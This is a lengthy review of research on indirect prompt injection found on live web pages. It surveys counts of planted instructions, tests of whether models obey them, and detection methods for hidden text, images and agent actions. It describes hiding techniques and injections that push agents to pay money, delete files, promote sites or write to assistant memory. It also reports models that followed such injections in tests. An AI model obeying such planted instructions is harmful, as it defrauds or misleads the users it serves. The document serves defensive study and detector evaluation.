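*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026), reports the largest systematic count. The four researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected servers.

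The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches by grouping and manual review. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Of 31,206 matches, the researchers confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system, found on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl data can show how common the instructions are, because the team searched the other two services specifically for pages with injections. The researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, or about one in 124,000. That rate largely determines how many of a detector's alarms would be false.

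The pages are also far from independent. The Common Crawl injections came from only 285 hosts, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the combined data. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, with about one page on each. Nearly the same number of hosts put injections in one particular HTTP header, so these are probably the same hosts, sharing a server configuration. A single operator could therefore run half of the hosts in the study.

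Just over half of the injections (7,887 of 15,387) are in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before a web page. Browsers use headers without displaying them, and most agents never pass them to a model. A model would see these instructions only if a program gave it the server's raw response.

The study found that about 70% of injections were in headers, comments, metadata and data written for search engines, which browsers never render. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of these injections as concealed and 236 as visible. Most of the others had disappeared.

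Adding the concealed injections brings the hidden share to about 87%, but this figure is less reliable than the 70%. The researchers counted text as concealed if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility guidelines' minimum for ordinary text. People can easily read plenty of text below that limit, such as medium grey on white. This test flagged 2,397 injections, though many also met another test for concealment.

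The choice of search phrases also affects the results. The paper reports that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers searched for phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The search could easily miss a line that politely asks assistants to rank certain headphones first. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and acknowledge that it may miss disguised or non-English instructions and pages that show the text only to AI visitors.

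The sites' own operators placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Contributors, such as people posting job adverts or marketplace listings, placed 17.6%, and comments and other user interactions accounted for 1.8%. The most worrying situation for a shopping agent, in which a stranger controls part of an honest site, therefore occurs, but in a minority of cases.

Google used the same archive for its April 2026 report, *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent behind each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

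The report gives no totals with that percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google's researchers found little sophistication in the attempts and no significant use of the advanced data theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Based on this, AI News (2026) claimed that public web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had found text that would try to manipulate an agent, which is weaker evidence than a successful hijacking. Historical data also suggest that the problem developed more slowly than the headline implies. Khodayari and colleagues found older archived copies of most of their pages, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

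### Separating jokes and notices from fraud

Site owners have many reasons to address AI systems in their pages. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some injections had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model or its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
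| Replacing the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving someone's reputation or visibility | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but it mostly means telling the model to produce random numbers, nonsense or very long answers. A site owner could easily use this to annoy companies that copy the site's content. Judging by the host counts, at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both disruptive and protective injections, which supports this reading.

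The category closest to the headphone banner is promotion of content or products, with 1,040 injections on 35 hosts. Another 502 injections, on 85 hosts, were instructions to give positive reviews. These are genuine attempts to influence what AI systems recommend, but they are a small share of the total. The paper has no category for unauthorised payments, and the documented examples come from security companies.

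Unit 42 describes several live web pages with text aimed at AI agents. One had hidden instructions to buy a pair of running shoes, another had a request for a donation, and a third had an attempt to subscribe the user to a paid software plan. A gambling site impersonating a known betting brand had plain text in its footer presenting it as the only trusted source.

Unit 42 ranks attacks by the harm they would cause if they worked, so it rates a comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical" even if the comment's author meant it as a joke. In the company's data on attackers' aims, the most common was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and evading content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases these percentages are based on. They closely match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample could be very small, though larger numbers would also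 fit.

Google's researchers also found commands to delete files. They thought the example they published was unlikely to work, and they attributed most pages with such commands to individuals running experiments or playing pranks. They put attempts to keep AI systems away in a separate group. Some of these are simple requests, and others are more aggressive, such as one that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

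The security company Forcepoint published a collection of ten live injections on 22 April 2026, in the same week as Google's report. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, treats all ten as attacks, but their likely motives differ a great deal:

- Two sought money. One asked for a PayPal transfer of $5,000 and the other for a donation.
- Two promoted the site or its author, although one of these also asked the model to keep mentioning cows.
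- Two tried to make the model refuse to answer. One invoked copyright and asked for a poem about corn instead. The other imitated an internal safety code, under a label in the page code that called it "AI funnies".
- One asked for a secret key and told the model not to reveal "the flag", which is the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle.
- The remaining three contained a command to delete files, directions to an administration page, and a template that Sewani thinks attackers may use to test which AI systems are vulnerable.

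Sewani suggests that the "funnies" label is meant to make the injection look innocent to anyone inspecting the code. It could also be a joke. He sees the exact amount and steps in the PayPal request as signs of a serious attack, but someone trying to steal from agents would probably ask for less than $5,000.

The article also describes every case as ending with an agent taking a real-world action, but it documents no agent that did so. Shared templates may suggest organised tools, as the article claims, but people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition and still say that their data don't show coordination.

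Adding these collections together would count at least one site twice, because Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the site with the PayPal request. Forcepoint's example of traffic redirection also closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host, so it may be the same site. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presents the Google and Forcepoint reports as evidence that traps are gradually filling the web. The reports show that people are planting instructions, but ten examples and an unspecified total aren't enough to show how common this is.

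Even a sensible warning on a web page can look like an injection if it gives instructions to an AI model. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a visible directive telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

### Whether models follow the live instructions

To test whether the live instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. They chose 100 distinct injections and gave each page to the models in four forms. They checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand for signs that the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

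| Form of the page | Trials in which the model followed the injection |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% |
| Structured list of the page's elements | 1.1% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% |

The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8.0%, for small open models that received plain text. Commercial models followed it in only 5 of their 800 trials and pointed it out most often, in about a quarter of trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

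The researchers think plain text is riskier because it lacks the evidence that an instruction was hidden. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is in an invisible element. After the software strips out the tags, the sentence looks like the rest of the article.

HTML and raw responses were also too long for some models, so 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw response trials failed. This doesn't explain much of the difference in the table, because leaving out the failed trials would only raise the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%. However, the small models failed most often, and they were also the most likely to obey.

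The 8% figure could overstate or understate the risk to a shopping agent. Extracting plain text removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that form, and the rate among those that did would then be higher. Most of the live injections also contain instructions that conflict with summarising a page, such as printing random numbers. A line about ranking headphones doesn't conflict with a shopping task, so models may be more likely to follow it.

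Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* is closer to a test of fraud. The security company examined a website that posed as documentation for a Python library and appeared prominently in search results. An AI coding agent that looked up the library would read that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error.

The attacker put this claim in JSON-LD, a format that describes a page's contents to search engines, and added similar instructions in off-screen text. The page also offered a fake access key for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.

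Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment where no real money could move. Four models, all from before 2026, paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tested each model, so a few of the other 22 might also have paid on another attempt.

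It isn't clear how much the hidden instructions contributed, because the visible page also told developers to pay. That false claim could fool a person too, and *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) notes that people do get caught. To measure the effect of the hidden instructions, Zscaler would have to remove them, keep the visible demand for payment, and count how many models still paid.

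The company calls the results "measurable real-world impact", although its agent ran in a sandbox. The attacker's real cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the website requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker told the outlet that attackers might choose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. This is plausible, and victims might also not notice such small losses, so an absence of complaints wouldn't prove that the scam had failed.

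Zscaler linked the site to ten repositories on the code-sharing platform GitHub, which led to similar sites, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had found.

In a second campaign, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. The site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as genuine when Zscaler also gave them the real site. When Zscaler left out the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that looks up a company's known address before trusting a page would therefore avoid some of these mistakes.

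### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The clearest evidence that ordinary companies use hidden instructions for marketing comes from Microsoft (2026). On 10 February, its security researchers described a technique they call AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which websites hide instructions in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

As Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* explains, clicking such a button opens an AI assistant. The button's link contains a ready-made request, much as a link to a search engine can contain search terms. The visitor expects a request for a summary, but the link also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first in future.

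Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It also found freely available tools for creating them, and The Decoder reports that a simple website plug-in is enough. So a marketing department could use the technique without knowing anything about security.

Unlike the other cases, these buttons deliver the instruction through a link, and the model receives it as if the user had typed it. The instruction hierarchy therefore gives the company's request the same priority as the user's own.

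The effect could also last much longer than a banner's. Assistants with a memory feature save facts about the user and use them in later conversations. Someone who clicks a headphone maker's button while reading an article might ask for headphone recommendations a month later and get an answer influenced by the saved instruction. Checking the web pages used in that later conversation wouldn't reveal the instruction, because it is stored in the assistant's memory.

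Microsoft says the buttons "attempt to" place commands in the assistant's memory, so its figure of 31 counts companies that tried, not assistants that changed their recommendations. Whether an attempt works depends on how the assistant fills in requests from links and what it can save. According to The Decoder, Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking it and to review and delete their assistant's saved memories regularly.

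### Instructions inside images on live pages

None of these investigations reports a confirmed live case of a hidden instruction inside an image file, but most were unlikely to find one. Khodayari and colleagues analysed only text and acknowledge that their method misses injections in images. The "snapshots" in their compliance tests were structured text, not pictures. Google searched HTML and the plain text extracted from it, and Forcepoint searched for telltale phrases. The buttons in Microsoft's report carried their instructions in links.

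Instructions attached to images, for example in their written descriptions, were also rare in the text data. Only one of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found was in an HTML image element.

The closest example of a live image case is on the military glasses page. One of its scripts drew text on a canvas, an area of a web page where code can paint pixels directly, so the words were part of a picture rather than text in the page's structure. Unit 42 says that some AI scrapers could still recover them with OCR or through accessibility features. But the script produced the words from text in the page's code, so a scanner could find them without examining any image. There is no evidence that an agent read the text on the canvas and obeyed it.

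Searching properly for instructions hidden in images would be much harder than these surveys. Common Crawl mostly stores page code, so researchers would have to collect the pictures separately and examine them at the sizes AI systems use, since the text in the Trail of Bits attacks appeared only after the images were shrunk. Computed pixel changes would be even harder to find because they contain no words.

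Advertising services usually choose banner adverts when a visitor opens a page and load them separately from the rest of the page. *AdInject* delivered its test adverts the same way. An archived copy of a shop's homepage may therefore contain the code for an advert slot but none of the adverts that shoppers saw.

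## How detectors look for hidden instructions

In the surveys of live pages, people checked thousands of matches by hand. An agent or an advertising platform has to judge each page or advert within seconds, so researchers have built detectors that do this automatically. The detectors differ mainly in their input, which can be the page's code, a picture of it, the user's request or the action the agent is about to take.

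Two versions of the headphone banner help to compare the detection methods. The ordinary version has a photograph, a price and the words "Buy now, offer ends tonight" on a white background. The other adds an instruction for any AI reviewer to approve the advert, written in the same pale grey as before (250 on a white of 255). A detector is useful to an advertising platform only if it passes the ordinary banner and flags the altered one. The comparison below is inferred from how each method works, not from a test.

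Researchers usually report a detector's recall, which is the share of attacks it flags, and its precision, which is the share of flagged items that are attacks. They also report its false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags.

### Why "Buy now" is weak evidence

Many injections are commands, and some add urgency, but honest adverts also use both. A filter that looked for commands and deadlines would flag a large share of all advertising.

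The strength of any sign depends on how much more often it appears in attacks than in honest adverts:

strength = share of attacks with the sign / share of honest adverts with the sign

Suppose 90% of attacks and 80% of honest adverts contain a command. The strength of this evidence is the first rate divided by the second, about 1.1, so finding a command barely helps the detector identify an attack. If half of attacks address an AI reviewer, but only one honest advert in 10,000 does, the strength is 5,000. These figures are invented, but addressing an AI reviewer is probably stronger evidence than a command in real data too.

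Even phrases typical of injections often appear in harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues found such phrases on 999 hosts in the Common Crawl archive, but confirmed injections on only 285.

Text addressed to an AI is better evidence of an attack, because an honest advertiser is trying to reach people. But harmless text can also address an AI. Some site owners openly ask AI crawlers to stay away, and an advert for AI software may suggest things to say to an assistant. An attacker can also avoid addressing anyone, for example by writing a fake verdict in the format a reviewer would use.

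Concealed text is another useful sign, since advertisers rarely pay for words that nobody can see. But web pages contain plenty of legitimate invisible text, such as the items in closed menus and explanations for screen-reader users, and pale small print is common in honest adverts. Some attacks also conceal nothing, such as the false close buttons in *AdInject*.

A request unrelated to the user's task also looks suspicious, especially if a shopper's agent receives a request for a password. With adverts, however, relying on this sign can lead to both false alarms and missed instructions. A car insurance advert on a news page is harmless, even though it has nothing to do with reading the news. A hidden instruction about ranking headphones may be missed because it is relevant to a search for headphones.

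Detectors raise fewer false alarms if they flag only text that is both invisible and phrased as a command. They can still flag harmless text, such as a hidden label that tells blind visitors to press Enter to buy.

### Comparing the code with the visible page

Text that is in a page's code but missing from the rendered page is hidden from people. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, turned this idea into a tool for web pages and PDF files. The tool works in four steps:

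1. It takes each block of text in the code and looks for passages similar to ten suspicious phrases. One of the phrases is addressed to AI reviewers, although Murray was thinking of academic papers.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the area the block occupies on the rendered page and cuts out that part of the picture.
3. It runs OCR on the cut-out.
4. It reports any suspicious words that the OCR didn't find.

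The tool can detect hidden text without identifying how an attacker hid it, because transparent letters, covered letters and letters placed off the page all leave words in the code that are missing from the picture. It found the hidden prompts in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods.

Murray reports a false alarm rate of about 0.092%, or roughly one document in 1,100, on papers accepted by a machine learning conference. Such papers contain few instructions to buy and little text for screen readers, so the rate would probably be higher on shop pages.

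OCR can read fainter text than people can. Tesseract, the OCR program in Murray's tool, read letters with a brightness of 254 on white, so it would count some hidden text as visible. Murray reduces this problem by blurring low-contrast areas first, which brings the software closer to human eyesight.

A faster method skips OCR and uses the browser's data on how each piece of text is displayed. Khodayari and colleagues checked the text's size and contrast, and whether the page clipped or covered it. But the developer has to anticipate each way of hiding text.

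Neither method helps with words inside an image file, because the code contains no matching text to compare. A detector that instead looked for words in the picture that are missing from the code would constantly flag honest adverts, because almost every banner has such words. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in documents, notes that a detector that reads only embedded text may miss instructions in the pixels, while one that relies only on OCR may miss content hidden in the file.

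### Reading the picture with OCR

A scanner can check an image file by extracting its words with OCR and passing them to a text classifier, a program that labels text as harmless or suspicious. The scanner should read the image at the size the model will receive because of image-scaling attacks.

The scanner can also increase the contrast first. On the altered banner, stretching the range from 245 to 255 to cover the whole scale makes the grey line stand out much more:

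new brightness = (old brightness − 245) × 25.5

White stays at 255 while the grey falls from 250 to about 128, which raises the contrast ratio from 1.04 to about 4. The contrast stretch also magnifies compression noise. It only helps with pale text on a pale background, so a scanner would need to repeat it over other ranges to find faint text on darker areas.

A scanner like this needs OCR that can read at least as much as the model can, whereas PhantomLint needs OCR that reads no more than people do. Running both kinds of OCR on one banner would extend Murray's comparison to pictures. A model might read words that appear only in the high-contrast version, while people might miss them. Pale watermarks and small print would also show up, so the scanner would still have to interpret the words.

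That second stage can be the weaker one. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) extracted text from attacked screenshots and ran five existing text detectors on it, the best of which found 29% of the attacks. Many of the attacks contained no explicit instruction, and some worked through pixel changes alone. The OCR model in this comparison also took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot.

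Extracted text also loses its visual context. A sentence asking someone to click a button may look ordinary as text but suspicious in a box that covers the page. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, text detectors missed almost all the malicious text in a set of pop-ups, while GPT-4o recognised 75% of the same attacks from screenshots.

OCR screening would also miss commands drawn as pictures, and letters distorted in the way DeepKeep describes.

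### SnapGuard's combination of texture and phrases

Du and colleagues built SnapGuard, a detector that receives only a screenshot, without the user's task or the page's code. It combines a measurement of the image's texture with a search for suspicious phrases.

For the texture, it calculates the gradient at each pixel, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. It then works out how much the gradients vary across the whole image:

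score = average of g² − (average of g)²

Here g is the size of the gradient at a pixel. Du and colleagues argue that malicious content makes an image unusually smooth, so SnapGuard treats a score below 4,450 as suspicious. They chose this threshold to limit false alarms from the texture test to 5%. In their examples, two harmless images scored 17,360 and 16,822, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

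Suppose half the pixels on a busy page have a gradient (g) of 200 and the rest have none. The average of g² is 20,000 and the average of g is 100, so the score is 20,000 − 100² = 10,000. On a plainer page, where only a tenth of the pixels have a gradient of 200, the score is 4,000 − 20² = 3,600. SnapGuard would flag the plainer page as suspicious even if it were harmless.

If adding the grey line gave a tenth of the busy page's pixels a gradient of 5 instead of 0, the score would fall only from 10,000 to about 9,900. The score therefore depends far more on the page's overall design than on a faint line of text. An advert with no hidden instructions could fail the test just because it has a lot of white space.

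SnapGuard copies the image and inverts every pixel brighter than 240 in the copy. It runs OCR on the original and the copy, then looks for four kinds of phrase: prompts to interact, requests for passwords or other credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions.

The inversion helps much more with some shades of grey than with others. Letters with a brightness of 240 stay as they are while the white around them turns black, so the difference grows from 15 levels to 240. But the altered banner's grey of 250 becomes 5 and its white becomes 0, so the difference stays at five levels. SnapGuard might still find the line because it also uses Tesseract, which read even fainter letters in Murray's work.

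Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious samples from eight attacks and 948 harmless ones. Its average recall was 66%, and it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless separate images and 14% of harmless screenshots. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.75. A check took 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent on OCR.

The researchers also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. Without the texture test, recall fell to 49% and the average false alarm rate fell from 9% to 5%. Replacing the phrase patterns with a general language model cut recall to 37% and doubled false alarms to 18%. The patterns therefore worked well on this test set, but they may work less well on adverts, because honest adverts also contain prompts to interact and invitations to follow a link.

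### Classifiers on embeddings

Embedding classifiers don't look for particular words or textures. The classifier takes the numbers that an embedding model produces for an image or text, z₁, z₂ and so on, and calculates the probability of an attack:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b))

The classifier learns the weights w and the constant b from examples labelled harmless or malicious. In Du and colleagues' tests, an image classifier of this kind took only 0.04 seconds per image.

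A detector's results depend heavily on its training examples and the test data. *WAInjectBench* reports that its image classifier flagged only about 0.3% of harmless images, but performed poorly on most attacks. When Du and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier, it flagged 25% of harmless images and 44% of attacks. They had trained it partly on everyday photographs, which look very different from web pages. Their text classifier flagged neither harmless nor malicious text.

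An image classifier would probably label both banners the same way. Du and colleagues used an embedding model, a version of CLIP, that shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels. In a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, 12-pixel letters would shrink to about 2 pixels, and the grey line would almost certainly disappear.

A text classifier can also miss a short instruction if it makes one embedding for a whole page, because a single line among hundreds may hardly change that embedding. PhantomLint uses the same text embedding model as Du and colleagues' classifier, but avoids this problem by comparing short passages with its list of phrases.

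### Guard models that read the page with the agent

A guard model is a second AI model that checks the agent's input. Chen, Cao and colleagues (*WebAgentGuard*, 2026) built one that receives the user's task, a screenshot and the text from the page's code. It writes out its reasoning, then classifies the page as malicious or not. If the page is classified as malicious, the system asks the user whether to continue and ends the task if the user says no.

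The guard runs while the agent decides on its next action. The larger version took 3.2 seconds and the agents in the test took more than 5, so the guard added no waiting time.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard on web pages written by GPT-5. They made malicious examples by inserting instructions from a general collection at random places in the pages. On their own evaluation set, the larger version of the guard had a recall of 98.4% and raised no false alarms on 500 harmless pages. On a separate set of pop-up attacks, its recall was 90.2% and its precision was 91.3%.

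Adding the guard slightly reduced agents' success on harmless tasks, more so on shopping tasks than on map tasks. The researchers attribute this difference to shopping tasks requiring more steps. Agents regained part of the lost success when the user could approve a harmless page once. In the failures the researchers examined, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its reasoning but did not account for it later, and classified the page as harmless.

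Harmless and malicious training pages differed mainly in whether someone had inserted an instruction. A guard trained on these pages could learn to treat any out-of-place command as an attack, which would be a problem for adverts.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later guard from an overlapping team, addressed this problem. The team took real websites and realistic copies of services such as email and online shops, and made two versions of each page, one with a malicious message and one with a harmless message of the same type, such as a banner, badge or pop-up. Because both versions contained an added element, WARD had to learn to tell them apart by the request in the message.

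WARD receives the same three inputs as WebAgentGuard. It reports whether the page is malicious and explains why. It also reports what the attacker wants and whether the problem is in the code, the screenshot or both. Its main training set has about 178,000 samples, split almost evenly between harmless and malicious.

A guard also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write instructions for the guard itself. Cao and colleagues added 10,500 examples of such attacks to the training data for their guard, WARD. They then had another model repeatedly rewrite attacks until some got past WARD, and trained WARD on the successful ones.

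On the team's own test set, the smaller version of WARD had a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 99.1%. That works out to about 14 false alarms on the set's 1,500 harmless samples, or 0.9%. The team also ran WARD alongside a GPT-4o agent on 802 harmless web tasks. WARD raised a false alarm on about 20 of the 7,605 steps, or 0.26%, and the agent failed about three tasks as a result.

These are very good results, but they don't show how WARD would treat real advertising. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the harmless and the malicious messages for the training data. The 802 tasks came from WebArena, whose copies of a shop, a forum and other websites don't carry live adverts.

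WARD can flag the altered banner only if it can read the grey line. Cao and colleagues describe varying the fonts and background images in their training data, but not the contrast of the text. A model with 0.8 billion parameters may also be worse at reading faint text than the agent it protects. If so, an attacker could choose a shade that only the agent can read.

Both guards can also miss instructions because they simplify the page's code. Chen and colleagues remove styling, scripts and tag attributes because they believe agents don't perceive them directly. But this also removes a banner's written description, which many agents do receive. WARD keeps only the text and tag names, so it would apparently lose the description too. An instruction placed there could reach the agent without passing through the guard. Without the styling, the guard also has to compare the text with the screenshot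 to tell that a sentence was hidden.

### Checking the action against the task

DeAction, described in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), checks each action just before the agent carries it out, so it doesn't need to decide whether a page is malicious. An action passes if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and could reasonably help to complete the task.

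DeAction receives the task, a summary of what has happened so far, the current screenshot and the proposed action. A language model first checks the action quickly and approves it if it is clearly a normal step. Otherwise, the model does a longer, four-part analysis. It looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action means, predicts what will happen next, and compares all this with the task.

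When DeAction rejects an action, it explains the problem to the agent and lets it try again, up to three times in tests. Of the actions it flagged while agents were working, 78% ended in an acceptable correction.

Ning and colleagues tested the detector on 2,264 actions that people had labelled. With its best model, it caught 76.8% of the actions that departed from the task, with a precision of 89.9%. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of acceptable actions. In live tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent from 60% to 6%. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 42.9% to 40.7%. The check took about a quarter of the time per step.

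One advantage of this approach for advertising is that an honest advert doesn't trigger an alarm just by being on the page. If the agent abandons its task to click "Buy now", DeAction can stop it whether or not the advert contained an injection.

The quick check may miss an attack when the action the attacker wants looks like part of the task. If a user asks for headphones, clicking on the advertised pair is a normal step, so the quick check could approve it before the longer analysis looks for an injected instruction. Similarly, an AI advert reviewer's job is to approve or reject adverts, so checking the action wouldn't show whether a hidden line in the advert had influenced an approval.

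DeAction also has to predict where a click will lead. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) that a screenshot shows a button's label but not the address behind it. A "Continue" button could start a harmful download. The address is normally in an HTML attribute, so guards that remove attributes could miss it too.

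### The two banners in each detector

The table assumes that each banner is an image file, and that the detector protects an AI reviewer looking at it on a page.

| Method | Ordinary banner | Banner with the faint line |
|---|---|---|
| Code compared with the visible page | Passes | Passes, because the line isn't in the code |
| OCR and a text classifier | Passes if the classifier tolerates sales language | Flagged if OCR reads the line and the classifier recognises it |
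| SnapGuard | May be flagged for plain design or an invitation to click | Flagged if OCR reads the line, or for the same reasons as the ordinary banner |
| Image embedding classifier | Depends on the training examples | Almost certainly the same verdict as the ordinary banner |
| WebAgentGuard | Probably passes, but its training didn't pair honest and malicious adverts | Flagged if the guard can read the line |
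| WARD | Probably passes, because its training included harmless banners | Flagged if the guard can read the line |
| DeAction | Passes | May pass, because approving adverts is the reviewer's job |

A detector that flags a banner with a hidden instruction hasn't necessarily found the instruction, because it might also flag the same banner without it. SnapGuard, for example, could flag both versions because of their white backgrounds. A fair test would therefore use matched pairs of adverts, with and without the hidden instruction, and count how often a detector flags only the one that contains it.

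The result would also change if the advertiser built the banner from HTML text instead of an image. PhantomLint would suit this version well because the line is hidden and resembles a phrase on its list. It could find the line in the code and detect that it was missing from the rendered page, if the tool's blurring stopped OCR from reading the pale letters.

### A perturbed image with no text

Comparing the code with the page and screening with OCR would both miss computed pixel changes. Cao and colleagues say WARD may miss them too, but consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one. WebAgentGuard was trained on written instructions, so it would probably miss these changes too.

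Methods that measure the image itself have a better chance of detecting an attack. One of the attacks in SnapGuard's tests makes small changes to product pictures. SnapGuard flagged 75% of these pictures when it received them on their own, compared with 4% of harmless images. It flagged only 13% of screenshots from the same family of attacks, about the same as its 14% rate for harmless screenshots. SnapGuard might therefore help an advert reviewer that receives the original file, but would be of little use to a shopping agent that sees the whole page.

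The 75% figure also needs checking, because SnapGuard's texture test looks for unusually smooth images, while small pixel changes usually add fine detail. The attacked pictures may have been plainer than the harmless ones to begin with. Running the test on each picture before and after the attack would show whether SnapGuard detected the changes or just the style of the picture.

JailGuard, an older detector, makes several slightly altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's answers to them differ. This could work because computed perturbations often stop working when the image is slightly altered. In Du and colleagues' tests, however, JailGuard flagged 45% of the perturbed product pictures and 54% of harmless images, so its alarms were not evidence of an attack.

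DeAction checks whether an agent's action fits the user's task, whatever caused the action, so it could stop an agent that a perturbed banner had sent to an unrelated page. But it would probably allow an attack like Han and colleagues' WebMirage, in which the user wants a guitar and a perturbed image makes the agent buy the attacker's guitar, because that purchase fits the task.

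## How well detectors perform when tested

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the teams that built the detectors. A team that picks its own attacks and harmless pages can easily end up testing on material that resembles its training data. When other researchers tested several of these detectors on different pages, the detectors usually did much worse.

### Explicit instructions and everything else

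*WAInjectBench* tests detectors on six published attacks against web agents. The researchers collected 991 malicious texts, such as comments, emails and image captions, and 2,022 malicious images, most of them screenshots. They added 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images of similar kinds, so that a detector couldn't do well just by telling an email from a web page.

The researchers tested five text detectors and five image detectors. They also tested each group of five as a combination that raises an alarm if any one of its detectors does. Two of the researchers had also worked on DataSentinel, one of the text detectors, so the comparison isn't fully independent. DataSentinel came second among the text detectors, behind PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction.

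The table gives the share of each attack that the best single detector found:

| Attack | Best text detector | Best image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in pop-ups, emails and messages | 96% of page text, 55% of emails and messages | 94% |
| Instructions in almost transparent page elements | 100% | 78% |
| Instructions in forum comments and issue reports | 61% | 93% |
| Pop-ups with a short instruction to click among other text | 1% | 75% |
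| Product pictures with computed pixel changes | 40% of captions with an instruction, 8% of those without | 13% |
| Misleading form labels without an instruction | 0% | Not tested |
| Whole pages with computed pixel changes | Not tested | 6% |

The pixel changes in the product pictures make a captioning model write a misleading caption, which the agent then reads. The text detectors received that caption.

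Many detectors can recognise a plain command, but they mostly miss attacks that contain no explicit instruction or that rely on pixel changes people can't see. Some of these misses reflect less badly on the detectors than they seem to. For example, a caption that gives a false price is a lie about a product and not a prompt injection by the definitions used here, so a detector that looks for instructions can't be expected to flag it, even though the shopper would still lose money.

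The combined image detector flagged 12.8% of the pages with computed pixel changes and 16.8% of harmless screenshots, so a flag gave no evidence of an attack.

Individual detectors rarely raised false alarms on single items. PromptArmor flagged about 0.1% of harmless texts, and an image detector that used GPT-4o flagged 0.2% of harmless images. But a web page contains many pieces of text, and one false alarm can condemn the whole page. If a page has n pieces and the detector wrongly flags each with probability f, then:

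chance of a false alarm on the page = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The harmless comments in the benchmark came from 120 pages, with an average of 6.7 per page. The combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of them, which would put at least one false flag on about 15.5% of pages. At PromptArmor's rate of 0.1%, a page with 100 pieces of text would have about a 10% chance of a false flag. These estimates assume that errors are independent, but errors on the same page probably aren't, so the true page rates may be lower.

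In a further test, the researchers rewrote the forum comments by hand to remove explicit instructions but keep their purpose. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample had only 84 comments and the rate for the same unaltered comments was 61% in the main results. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might handle indirect wording better.

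### Why a good score may not carry over

The researchers also trained a text classifier on some of the forum comments. It caught 90% of the comments it hadn't seen, but none of the other attacks. A detector can therefore learn to recognize one team's attacks without learning much about injections in general.

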